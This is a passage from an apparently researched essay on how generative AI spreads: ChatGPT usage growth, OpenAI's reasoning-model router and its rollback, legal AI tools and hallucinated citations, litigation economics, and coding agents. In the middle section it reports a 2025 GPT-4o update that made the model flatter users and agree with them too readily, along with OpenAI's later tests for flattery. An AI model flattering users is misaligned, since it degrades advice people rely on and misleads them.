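*After the ChatGPT Moment*, by the research group Epoch AI, makes a better case for fast adoption by looking at a longer period. It examines how long American households took to adopt technologies such as electricity and the microwave oven. The time to reach 70% of households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. If these trends are extended to 2022, a new technology would take about 8 years to reach 10% of the population and 10.5 years to reach 30%. By Epoch's estimate, 10% of Americans used ChatGPT every week after just under two years, and 30% did about six months later.

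Dating the invention to GPT-3 instead of ChatGPT adds about two years, but adoption is still well ahead of the trend. The comparison has other weaknesses. Epoch compared individuals with households, estimated American users from their share of visits to the website, and included only technologies that eventually reached 70% of homes. Adoption was also fast partly because people already had phones and networks.

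Later totals suggest that ChatGPT was not mainly a curiosity. The table combines figures from Epoch, OpenAI's January 2026 report and the account Willison quotes. The last row comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

| Date | ChatGPT users |
|---|---|
| Five days after launch | 1 million |
| Early 2023 | 100 million a month |
| January 2024 | 110 million |
| December 2024 | 350 million |
| April 2025 | 500 million |
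| January 2026 | More than 800 million a week |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion a week (OpenAI's total) |

The figures are not all counted in the same way, and Epoch's total for January 2024 is well below the 200 million that Narayanan and Kapoor give for about that time. On either figure, growth slowed sharply after the first rush, as they said. But it then picked up, and the total rose about four and a half times between January 2024 and April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor published their objection in September 2025 but stopped at the end of the first year, which left out the period that most damages their argument. Threads is a poor comparison for a service that had 1.2 billion weekly users almost four years after its launch.

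How much people use ChatGPT is less clear. Epoch's figures imply that the share of users who paid fell from 5.5% to 4% between January 2024 and April 2025. Evans notes that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. But Altman said the volume of text OpenAI's systems processed had grown fiftyfold in the year to October 2024, which Epoch thinks could mean up to 20 times as much per user. Some of that growth may have come from longer replies. Surveys also disagree. Pew found little change in how often people used AI between 2022 and 2024, while Gallup found that frequent use rose from 11% to 19% between 2023 and 2025.

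Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, considers the pattern "totally normal, and boring even". He argues that hype encourages people to experiment, early adopters show others what is possible, and people keep a tool only if they find it useful. This reasonably describes how individuals decide, and it is compatible with very fast growth when a tool is free to try. Neither his account nor the weekly totals show how deep the change goes.

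## Model upgrades inside ChatGPT: does a new method spread at once?

Once a product has hundreds of millions of users, its maker can give them a new method within days by replacing the model inside it. Users don't have to install anything, and most don't make a new decision to adopt it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), GPT-5 became the default in ChatGPT for signed-in users on 7 August 2025, in place of five older models. A mill owner who wanted a better motor, by contrast, had to buy one and fit it. Because a better model can reach people through software they already use, most of the diffusion stage might seem to have disappeared.

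### Eleven months in a menu

Reasoning models are a good test because they were a new method as well as a new release. They use extra computation to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI (2024) introduced the first two in ChatGPT, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's reasoning model solved 83% of the problems, compared with 13% for GPT-4o.

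At first, only paying users had the new models, and they had to select them by hand from a menu. They could send o1-preview only 30 messages a week. It could not browse the web or read uploaded files, and OpenAI said GPT-4o would be better for many common requests. The company was already working on making ChatGPT choose the right model automatically.

Almost a year later, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, fewer than 1% of users used these models on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor found the number "frankly pretty depressing", although it supported their view. Altman gave more detailed figures on 10 August 2025, three days after GPT-5 came out, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes.

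| Share using a reasoning model each day | Before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | Under 1% | 7% |
| Plus subscribers | 7% | 24% |

The figure of under 1% therefore describes free users, but it is still about right for all users because so few paid. If 4% of users paid, as Epoch's figures imply for April 2025, and all of them behaved like Plus subscribers, the overall share was at most 1.2% before GPT-5 and nearly 8% afterwards.

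GPT-5 came with an automatic router, which sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model. It chose based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools the answer would need, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on how users behaved, including when they switched models themselves. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that developers had been combining models in this way since about 2018. The router was a new product design that brought an existing method to people who had not sought it out.

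In another post that Willison (2025) quotes, Altman said that the switcher had broken for part of launch day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some of the people disappointed with GPT-5 may have been getting the weaker of its two models.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the low use of reasoning models as evidence that people adopt new capabilities slowly. But free users' use of these models rose at least sevenfold within three days of a product change. This suggests the earlier figure mostly measured how few people opened a menu. In their own scheme, this eleven-month delay belongs to the innovation stage. They come close to accepting this in the same guide, where they call GPT-5 a good example of developers shifting attention from models to products.

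Altman's figures come from launch week, when many people were probably trying GPT-5 out of curiosity. They don't separate prompts that the router sent to a reasoning model from those where the user asked for one. They also count someone who received a single answer from a reasoning model in a day the same as someone who worked with it for hours.

### Use that went backwards

Most users later lost the router. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* that it was ending automatic switching on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. Users on these plans would get the fast model unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI said the change was meant to maximise choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points out that the fast model was also the cheapest in the new series, and that the change affected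 hundreds of millions of people.

| Date | Change in ChatGPT | How a user gets reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First reasoning models, for paying users | Pick the model from a menu |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, for all plans | ChatGPT decides, or the user asks for it |
| December 2025 | Switching ends on Free and Go | On those plans, select "Thinking" from a menu |
| March 2026 | Switching becomes an optional setting on other plans | Pick a model or turn switching on |
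| August 2026 | New controls | Press "Think" (Free and Go) or move a slider (Plus and Pro) |

Users' preferences seem to have been part of the reason. Reasoning models take longer to answer, and in January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time for subscribers because it had seen that they preferred faster responses. It made another small cut in February. According to The Decoder, many people also disliked not knowing which model would answer them. The Decoder argues that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers are often better. Teaching them would have been ordinary diffusion work and would have taken much longer than changing a default.

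Cost matters too, because a company can distribute a new model almost instantly but still has to pay for each use, and a reasoned answer uses more computing power than a quick one. Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks OpenAI's move into advertising is partly a way to fund the latest and most expensive models for the 90% or more of users who don't pay.

The router raised use very quickly, but that use depended on a setting OpenAI could reverse. Most free users who received reasoned answers in the autumn of 2025 had changed nothing to get them, and many probably did not notice when the reasoned answers stopped. A factory owner who had put a motor on every machine, by contrast, had reorganised the floor around the motors and would have noticed at once if they had gone.

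It is also becoming harder to tell who uses reasoning. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI released in November 2025 as its quick model, did a little reasoning on tougher questions. Since August 2026, a single model has given Plus and Pro subscribers both quick and slow answers, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still told free users to press a button for harder questions. But people who never press it may still get some benefit from reasoning, which a count of button presses would miss.

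### Deployment is not diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the claim that upgrades make AI spread at once by saying that "deployment is not diffusion". Deployment makes a capability available, but measuring diffusion requires finding out how many people use it, for how long and for what. They cite surveys by the American Medical Association in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Developers released much better models in that time, and any doctor with a browser could have used one. A change of one percentage point is too small to show a trend, and the figures are now old, but they do measure use for a particular purpose.

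Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why the spread of AI feels so sudden, which they had at first attributed to a cognitive bias. People who got the internet at home in the 1990s had usually waited years for computer prices to fall, and had meanwhile practised at work or at a friend's house. The connection was slow and there were few websites, so they learned gradually as the service improved. A new AI feature now reaches everybody on the same day, and each person has to decide straight away whether to use it, even if the answer is nearly always no. They think removing the wait has probably made diffusion only slightly faster.

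This account is convincing for features that people have to choose, such as the reasoning models before August 2025. It does not describe a change of default very well, because the user makes no decision. The people whom the router moved to a reasoning model were using it without having adopted it in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

The same difference appears when companies add AI to other software people already have. Google puts an AI-written summary above the links for many searches, and anyone who types such a search will see it. An AI assistant in a word processor can also reach an enormous number of people overnight, but it mostly does nothing until someone opens it with a task in mind. Counting everyone who has the assistant therefore measures deployment rather than use.

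ChatGPT's business version gives some idea of how many people never use such features. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that 14% of the people who used ChatGPT Enterprise in a given month had never used reasoning, and 12% had never used web search, even though their employers were paying for the product. Anyone who had tried a feature even once was left out of these figures, so the share who didn't use it regularly may have been higher.

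### Effects that arrive without a decision

An upgrade can help users who don't change what they do, most clearly by making answers more accurate. When OpenAI changed the default model for free users in August 2026, it tested the old and new models on financial, medical and legal questions that called for factual detail. Answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with the new model. Someone who asks about a drug interaction in the same words as last month is therefore less likely to get a wrong answer. ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by then, so even a modest improvement in ordinary answers would have a large total effect.

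Changes in how a model responds to people spread in the same way. In October 2025 OpenAI updated its quick model to recognise signs of distress and respond more carefully. People in distress are unlikely to look for such a feature in a menu, so it would hardly have worked unless it was on by default.

Harm can spread just as quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that unintentionally made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Users received the change without choosing it, and anyone who asked about a business plan or a quarrel with a relative might have received worse advice than the week before. OpenAI soon withdrew the update and then developed tests for flattery. It reported that GPT-5 gave flattering replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. OpenAI acknowledged that making a model less flattering can also make users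 less satisfied, so a company that judged its updates mainly by satisfaction could easily repeat the mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor list the harmful effects of flattering chatbots among the social effects of AI that surprised most observers, and they hold that risks arise when a company deploys a model. But flattery doesn't fit well with the view that effects come slowly because the later stages are slow. The update could affect so many people at once only because they already had the habit of asking ChatGPT for advice. That habit had taken more than two years to spread, but afterwards OpenAI could change ChatGPT's answers overnight.

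The withdrawal of GPT-4o a few months later shows how strong such habits can be. The model disappeared from the menu when GPT-5 arrived, and ITPro describes the reaction as a "fierce backlash". Altman announced the next day that Plus subscribers could keep it. Some people had grown attached to GPT-4o and its eagerness to please, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) says that others wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that subscribers' complaints shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

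OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Most users were on the free plan and could not choose GPT-4o, so that figure understates its popularity among those who could. If about 4% of users paid, roughly one in forty of them was still picking it six months after its replacement arrived. The protest came from a minority, but it led OpenAI to give some customers time to adjust to upgrades, although it could make every switch immediate. When it introduced GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it kept the GPT-5 models available to subscribers for three months. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that it did the same for paying users when it replaced the default model in May 2026.

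### What users still have to learn

An upgrade improves the answers to questions people already ask. Suppose 2% of someone's requests are hard, and a new model raises the success rate from 90% to 95% on easy requests and from 20% to 70% on hard ones. The upgrade gives this person about 6 more good answers in every 100. If 30% of the requests were hard, the same upgrade would give 18 or 19 more.

Most of the possible gain therefore depends on people bringing harder work to the model. But the old model failed at hard requests four times out of five, so sensible users will have stopped making them. Nothing on the screen shows that the same requests would now usually succeed, so people have to find out by trying again or hear it from somebody who has. Narayanan and Kapoor place this learning curve in early adoption.

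Trust also lags behind accuracy. If errors fall from 10 answers in 100 to 4, an accountant who checks every figure gets better drafts but saves little time, because the remaining errors look like correct answers. The larger saving comes when the accountant learns which figures no longer need checking. Frequent upgrades make this harder because some of what people learned about the old model doesn't apply to the new one. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, after only four months, and existing conversations with it continued automatically on newer models.

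Organisations also have more control than individuals over which models they use. A company's ChatGPT administrators can often decide which models staff may use. Developers who build software on OpenAI's models usually choose the version, and they could still use GPT-4o after it was removed from ChatGPT. A firm that has tested a process with one model can therefore delay upgrading.

Users can get a new method through a default model without buying, installing or even noticing it. Firms may still need to redesign their work, and OpenAI now sends its own engineers to help customers do that. At the tractor maker John Deere, these engineers have worked with the company and directly with farmers on personalised advice about applying pesticides.

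## Legal work: do general-purpose models shorten product development?

Replacing the model inside ChatGPT improved a product that people already used. A general enough model might also spare companies from building a separate product for each profession. Law is a good place to look for this effect, because lawyers work mostly with text, and software companies were selling them AI tools long before ChatGPT.

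### The ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, describes their ladder of generality. The ground represents hardware that can do only one job. The table lists the six rungs above it and the work each one saves.

| Rung | What a developer no longer has to do for each new task |
|---|---|
| Programmable computers | Build a new machine |
| Stored-program computers | Rewire or reset the machine by hand |
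| Machine learning | Write out the rules |
| Deep learning | Decide which features of the data matter |
| Pretrained models | Collect a very large set of examples |
| Instruction-tuned models | Train the model further; a written request is often enough |

Suppose a lawyer wants to find every contract that lets a supplier cancel if the client's company is sold. A programmer could write rules that search for certain phrases, but the rules would miss contracts that word the clause differently. With machine learning, lawyers mark a few hundred examples and the software learns to recognize such clauses. An instruction-tuned model needs only the contracts and the question. Narayanan and Kapoor do not know what the next step after instruction-tuned models will be, or whether there is one.

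In a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Paul Ohm gives a legal research tool built on a new language model as an example of innovation. Even if lawyers can put their research questions straight to the model, somebody still has to connect it to the other things a good answer depends on: an up-to-date collection of cases, a way to tell whether a higher court has overruled them, and often the client's own documents.

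### From document review to Harvey

The first widely used legal AI used machine learning. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails for the relevant ones. With technology-assisted review, lawyers label a sample of documents and a program uses the labels to classify the rest. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack found in 2011 that such methods could do at least as well as exhaustive human review, with people reading only about 2% of the documents. A US federal judge approved the technique for the first time in 2012. Lawyers still had to label a new sample for each case, and the program could only classify documents.

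Products based on language models came much faster. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Casetext, a legal research company with early access to the model, launched an assistant called CoCounsel on 1 March 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public. The product stage therefore took at most seven months. Casetext already had a database of case law and lawyers as customers, so a company starting from nothing would have needed longer. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, agreed to buy Casetext that June for $650 million.

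Harvey, a start-up founded in 2022, began a trial with the law firm Allen & Overy that November and was available to 3,500 of its lawyers by February 2023. In May 2025 Harvey reported that seven foundation models scored higher on its test of legal tasks than its own system had when first tested less than a year earlier. It began offering models from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI.

Within a year, better general models had overtaken whatever advantage Harvey had built into its original system. Yet investors valued the company at $8 billion that December. They presumably thought law firms would keep paying for the rest of the product, such as secure storage, control over who can see which files, and ready-made steps for common jobs.

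### What the bar exam showed

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that this figure seemed to rest on the February sitting, when many candidates are retaking an exam they failed in July. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile. Compared only with people who passed, it was around the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

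Current models are far better than GPT-4, but even a perfect bar exam score would be weak evidence that a model can practice law. Narayanan notes in his slides that lawyers don't spend all day answering bar exam questions. An exam question includes all the relevant facts and has an answer the examiners agree on, whereas a client may leave out the most important fact, and the lawyer has to notice that it's missing.

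The exam is a reasonable test for people because someone who can pass it can usually also run a meeting, keep a secret and remember what the client said last month, but a model that passes may have none of these abilities. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) makes a similar criticism of legal benchmarks in general, arguing that they overemphasise what language models are good at and neglect sustained reasoning and an understanding of context.

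### Specialist and general products compared

Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues tested specialist legal research tools in 2024 for *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). These tools retrieve cases and statutes from a publisher's database and use a language model to write an answer based on them. The researchers asked 202 legal questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 on its own. Some questions contained deliberate false premises, so the rates were probably lower in everyday use.

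The databases therefore helped, but less than some vendors had claimed when they advertised their products as free of hallucinations. The results are old, and the companies have since changed the models in these products.

Two controlled trials measured how much AI helps with legal tasks. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) gave 60 law students four writing tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. GPT-4 cut the time by 12% to 32%, depending on the task, and changed the quality only slightly. Schwarcz and colleagues (*AI-Powered Lawyering*, 2025) gave 127 students six tasks. The students worked without AI, with OpenAI's general reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a specialist product that retrieves legal sources.

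Both tools raised productivity in most of the tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. The general model, o1-preview, improved the students' analysis more than Vincent AI did, but it also introduced some invented material. Students using Vincent AI made up about as much as students using no AI, so the specialist product's main advantage over the general model was reliability. Neither trial tracked the work through to a client or a court.

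By late 2025, ChatGPT had become nearly as accurate as specialist legal research products. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, compared it with three specialist products on 200 questions about American law that October. ChatGPT and the specialist products each got about 80% right, and lawyers working without AI got about 70%. The specialist products scored about six points higher on citing authoritative sources. The biggest legal publishers did not take part, so the comparison leaves out the products with the largest databases.

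When nobody checks the sources an AI gives, invented citations can end up in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain these or other AI fabrications. It passed 500 cases before the end of 2025, when Charlotin was adding two or three a day, so the total should now be well above 1,000. These cases are a tiny fraction of all filings, but the database includes only fabrications that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, who used general chatbots because they could not afford a lawyer, let alone a specialist product.

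### An agent that works like an employee

The best argument against a lasting product stage is that a capable enough agent could use the software a firm already has. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called such an agent a "drop-in remote worker" in *Situational Awareness* (2024). It would join a company as a new employee does, read the company's documents, message colleagues and use the same programs they do. Nobody would have to design a special legal product, because the firm's word processor, email and research database would be enough.

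The firm might not need much reorganisation either. Senior lawyers have long corrected research and first drafts by junior lawyers, so an agent could work within the same system. Aschenbrenner also expected such agents to arrive before companies had finished fitting weaker models into their work, in which case the economic effect could be quite sudden.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, goes further. The car changed transport but not how baristas make coffee, whereas a fully general AI could do any job, including the new ones it creates. If the AI still can't do something, a developer can pay enough people to record themselves doing it and add the recordings to the next training run.

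At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released a legal plug-in for Claude Cowork, an agent that works with the files on a person's computer. The plug-in consists largely of written instructions for jobs such as reviewing a contract or sorting non-disclosure agreements. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer and RELX, which owns LexisNexis, each fell by more than 10%. Investors apparently feared that general agents would take business from legal publishers, but the fall came too soon to show how many lawyers would use the plug-in.

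The plug-in shows how small a legal product can be when it runs on a general-purpose model. Much of it is plain English that a lawyer could edit. But each legal department is supposed to add its own playbook, which sets out the terms it accepts, negotiates and refuses. A department that has never written these rules down has to work them out first. Anthropic also tells users to have a lawyer review the results.

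In a 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan rejects the idea of a drop-in worker. His first reason is that electric motors did not work well as drop-in replacements for steam engines. This is fairly weak evidence, because an agent in a law firm, unlike a motor in a factory, might learn how the place works.

His second reason is reliability. His team measured it separately from accuracy, using 10 to 12 metrics, for models released over about two years. The metrics covered how consistently an agent succeeds, how well it works when its surroundings change slightly, whether it detects its own failures, and how much damage those failures do. Accuracy rose dramatically over the period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

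Consistency matters a lot when a firm delegates work to an agent. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at 70% of tasks, in which case the firm can give it those tasks and keep the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, so a lawyer has to check all its work. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases. He concludes that an agent can currently be only two of general-purpose, automated, and suitable for high-stakes work. A general-purpose agent in a law firm would therefore need close human supervision.

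### Five obstacles in a law firm

Lawyers must keep clients' information confidential, and a large firm often has to keep some of its own lawyers from seeing certain files. An AI agent with access to all of a firm's files could carry information from one client's matter into another's. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that might learn from it. These problems look solvable, since firms already control which employees can open which folders, but solving them takes setup work that the drop-in argument tends to leave out.

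Checking time is harder to reduce. Suppose a brief has 20 citations and the agent gets each one wrong 2% of the time, independently. About a third of briefs will then contain at least one error. If a lawyer needs five minutes to check each citation, the brief takes an hour and forty minutes to check. Cutting the error rate to 0.2% leaves errors in only 4% of briefs, but a lawyer who wants to catch them still has to check every citation, which takes just as long.

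Software can easily confirm that a case exists, and an agent with access to a legal database could do this without a specialized legal product. It takes longer to judge whether the case supports the argument. Curl and colleagues also point out that even other lawyers find it hard to assess the quality of legal work after the outcome is known. A firm may therefore have little evidence to help it decide when it can safely check less.

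Liability gives lawyers a reason to keep checking a model's work. A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for what is in it. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A supervising lawyer is also responsible for a junior's mistakes, but the junior can lose a job or a licence and so has reasons to be careful. The firm can't count on an AI agent having such reasons, and a software contract may leave the firm with most of the loss.

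Rules on who may practise law mostly affect AI products that serve the public in place of a lawyer, rather than those that assist lawyers. Laws against unauthorised practice prohibit anyone without a licence from applying the law to a particular person's situation, and in some American states breaking them is a felony. LegalZoom, which automates simple documents, has faced claims of unauthorised practice in North Carolina, Missouri (2011), California (2017) and New Jersey (2024). It is unclear whether an AI tool can break these laws. An AI agent used inside a law firm largely avoids the question because a licensed lawyer takes responsibility for its work.

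Billing by the hour discourages law firms from saving time. If a lawyer charges $500 an hour and an agent cuts a ten-hour job to four hours, the firm loses $3,000 unless it finds more work or raises its rate. Companies' own legal departments and lawyers who charge fixed fees have the opposite incentive. If billing is a serious obstacle, in-house lawyers should adopt agents faster than law firms.

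A general agent might help small firms more with running the business than with legal work. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which lawyers spent 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on billable work and were paid for 1.6 of them. They spent much of the rest on finding clients, administration and chasing payments. Even instant legal drafting would leave more than 70% of that day unchanged, whereas an agent that can use email, a calendar and accounting software might save several hours. This supports the drop-in argument, because such work uses ordinary software and is subject to fewer of the legal profession's special rules.

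According to a comment on *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. A law firm could run a similar test by giving an agent a new employee's accounts and a week of ordinary work, with no help from engineers, then counting the hours its lawyers saved after subtracting the time they spent checking the agent's work.

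### Where the product work went

Some of the work of building applications has moved into the laboratories that train the models. According to *Large language models are general but not that general*, researchers who want a model to do well in a niche of healthcare or finance may first have to find or generate a lot of data about that niche, then clean and deduplicate it. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers may build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. A typical person can generalise from much less text and practice.

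theahura's proposal to record people at work would require much the same effort. It might well succeed, but developers would have to repeat it for many kinds of work, which is part of what a fully general model was supposed to make unnecessary. The laboratory at least does the work once for all its customers. A law firm that gets a model already trained to compare contracts doesn't have to know how many practice contracts that took.

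Other product work is now done with the customer. OpenAI has engineers at John Deere, other AI companies have engineers in similar roles, and Harvey employs former lawyers to help firms set up its software. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* classifies the OpenAI engineers' work as early adoption because they help customers get started. But connecting a model to a company's records, or turning a legal department's habits into instructions, is also product development for a single customer. Either way, companies would be unlikely to pay for these engineers if the model worked well without this setup.

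The engineers' presence is weaker evidence about the future. An agent that can write software might soon do much of their work. Narayanan also expects software to become specific to each team or person in the long run, so engineers who build for one client at a time could be an early sign of that change as much as a sign of delay.

A general-purpose model may not shorten the kind of learning from real use that Waymo needed. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan also discuss how people may be reluctant to be test subjects. Feedback can arrive much more slowly in law than it does for driverless cars, because a badly drafted clause may cause no trouble until a dispute years later.

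### When both sides have AI

Even if lawyers adopt AI and work much faster, their clients may not save money. Curl and colleagues distinguish the outputs of legal work, such as contracts and motions, from the outcomes clients want, such as winning a case or settling it on good terms. The outcome of a lawsuit often depends on doing better work than the other side, so if both sides use AI to produce more and better work, neither gains an advantage.

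A simple model from economics shows how the saving can disappear. Two sides are fighting over a stake V, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work done. One side buys x units of work, the other buys y, and each unit costs c. The first side's expected gain is:

V·x / (x + y) − c·x

Each side adds work until one more unit costs as much as it is expected to bring in. If V is the amount at stake and c is the cost of a unit of work, two equal sides each buy V/(4c) units and spend V/4, whatever c is. With $1 million at stake, each side spends $250,000. If AI makes legal work ten times cheaper, each side buys ten times as much, spends the same $250,000 and still has an even chance of winning.

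If only one side has AI, it wins 91% of the time and both sides spend about $83,000, so neither side wants to be the one without it. The result also depends on the amount of work being unlimited. If the judge limits both sides to the amount of work they did before AI, each spends only $25,000. Page limits and active management by judges could therefore allow AI to make lawsuits cheaper.

The main historical evidence concerns discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Digital search made documents easier to review, but there were also far more of them, and lawyers could raise an opponent's costs by requesting or handing over too many. Among Fortune 200 companies, average spending on larger cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that parties produced over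 a thousand pages for every page that appeared at trial.

These figures fit the argument but can't show that digitisation caused the increase, as Curl and colleagues acknowledge. Companies may have faced more or bigger lawsuits, and without digital search they might have paid even more.

Contracts show a similar pattern. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016. The legal scholar John Coates considers the added length a useful response to new legal risks, so some of the extra work may have been worth paying for. Negotiating a contract is also less adversarial than a lawsuit, since a good agreement can leave both parties better off.

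Judges may become the next constraint. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor, roughly estimates that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. He calculates that moving all $2.7 billion of civil legal aid to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30%. Judges could also use AI, and an early report from Brazil suggests it is helping courts there resolve cases faster. Curl and colleagues want people to keep making the decisions, but acknowledge that this is a value judgement rather than an empirical finding.

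People who now have no lawyer could gain much more. Over 70% of Americans sued by debt collectors lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York lets defendants answer by ticking boxes on a form, but one box asks whether they wish to invoke "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form. A federal judge protected them from prosecution for unauthorised practice of law, but an appeals court overturned the order. Any general chatbot can explain what laches means, so defendants hardly need a specialist product. But an organisation that offered them a chatbot for this purpose might be breaking the law.

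## Coding agents: users who go on inventing

Software developers have taken up AI agents faster than radiologists or lawyers have taken up their own AI tools. A programmer can often check an AI's code by running it, while a lawyer checking an AI-written brief has to read the cases it cites. Many developers have also changed the tools while using them, and AI companies have copied some of the changes.

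### From code completion to agents

In 2021 OpenAI trained a language model called Codex on public code. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, used Codex to build Copilot, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. Cursor built a whole code editor around language models. Since early 2025, agents have been able to take on complete tasks. They search a project's files, edit several of them, run the tests and try to fix whatever fails. Some let a developer hand over a task and come back later to review the result.

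*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives the dates for most of the products up to 2025. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) gives the date for OpenAI's agent, which is also called Codex. The adoption figures come from two surveys, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) and JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026).

| Stage | Step | Date |
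|---|---|---|
| Invention | Codex, a language model trained on code | 2021 |
| Innovation | Copilot preview; general launch | June 2021; June 2022 |
| Innovation | Cursor | March 2023 |
| Innovation | Claude Code; OpenAI's Codex agent | February 2025; April 2025 |
| Early adoption | 31% of Stack Overflow's respondents use agents at work | 2025 |
| Early adoption | 59% do | April 2026 |
| Early adoption | 90% of JetBrains' respondents use agents at least weekly | May–July 2026 |

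The surveys' results differ by more than a few months of growth can explain. Only 50% of Stack Overflow's 1,100 respondents used agents at least weekly. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and counted any use of agents "in one form or another". The share of Stack Overflow's respondents using no AI rose from 14% to 21% between its two surveys, which is odd during a boom, so its sample may also have changed. Even the lower figure means half the profession was using agents every week little more than a year after Claude Code came out.

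A logistic curve with an adoption speed k of 0.14 roughly fits the spread of factory motors. A rise from 31% to 59% in about a year gives a k of roughly 1.2, more than eight times as fast.

The change in how developers work is harder to measure. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers said that agents wrote about 47% of their code, and that they wrote 38% with some AI help and 27% by hand. These shares add up to 112%, so they are rough guesses. About 22% of developers relied on agents for more than 80% of their code. Most of Stack Overflow's respondents still supervised their agents, and 63% rarely or never let them run entirely on their own.

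Narayanan places all of this in early adoption. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he describes developers moving from "vibe coding", in which they accept whatever the model writes, to more disciplined ways of directing agents. He says that adaptation, the slow reorganisation of the industry, has not really started, even in software.

### Why programmers went first

Code is unusually easy to check. Compilers catch many mistakes immediately, automated tests catch others, and version control lets a team undo a bad change in minutes. This helped AI companies train the models and helped developers use them. But tests only check what somebody thought to test, and a company can't use them to find out whether its customers want a feature.

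Regulators also leave most programmers alone. Nobody needs a licence to write a shopping app, and no public insurer has to approve payment for code written by AI. Software for aircraft or medical devices is an exception, so agents should spread more slowly there if regulation matters much.

Programmers can also repair or replace a tool they dislike. Claude Code began as one engineer's prototype, and his colleagues were its first users. OpenCode, an open-source agent with no large company behind it, had reached 7% of developers by mid-2026, according to JetBrains. In most other professions, someone with an idea for a better tool has to persuade a software company to build it.

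Codex use appears to depend partly on a user's surroundings. Nearly all OpenAI staff use it every week. Among people who used ChatGPT or Codex in a 28-day period, 17.3% of those with business accounts used Codex, compared with fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, use would be similar wherever people have the same model. Comparing account types exaggerates the effect of surroundings, because many people with personal accounts have no software to write. But OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters also use Codex, in a workplace where use is unlimited and colleagues swap advice about it.

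### Diffusion as a kind of innovation

Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, found that users often invent things themselves, whereas the three-stage scheme puts them at the end, deciding whether to take what companies have made. His 1976 study traced the origins of 111 improvements to scientific instruments. For about 80% of the ones users considered important, a scientist had invented, built and tried out a prototype before any manufacturer did. He later called such people "lead users", who run into a need months or years before the rest of the market and have a lot to gain by meeting it.

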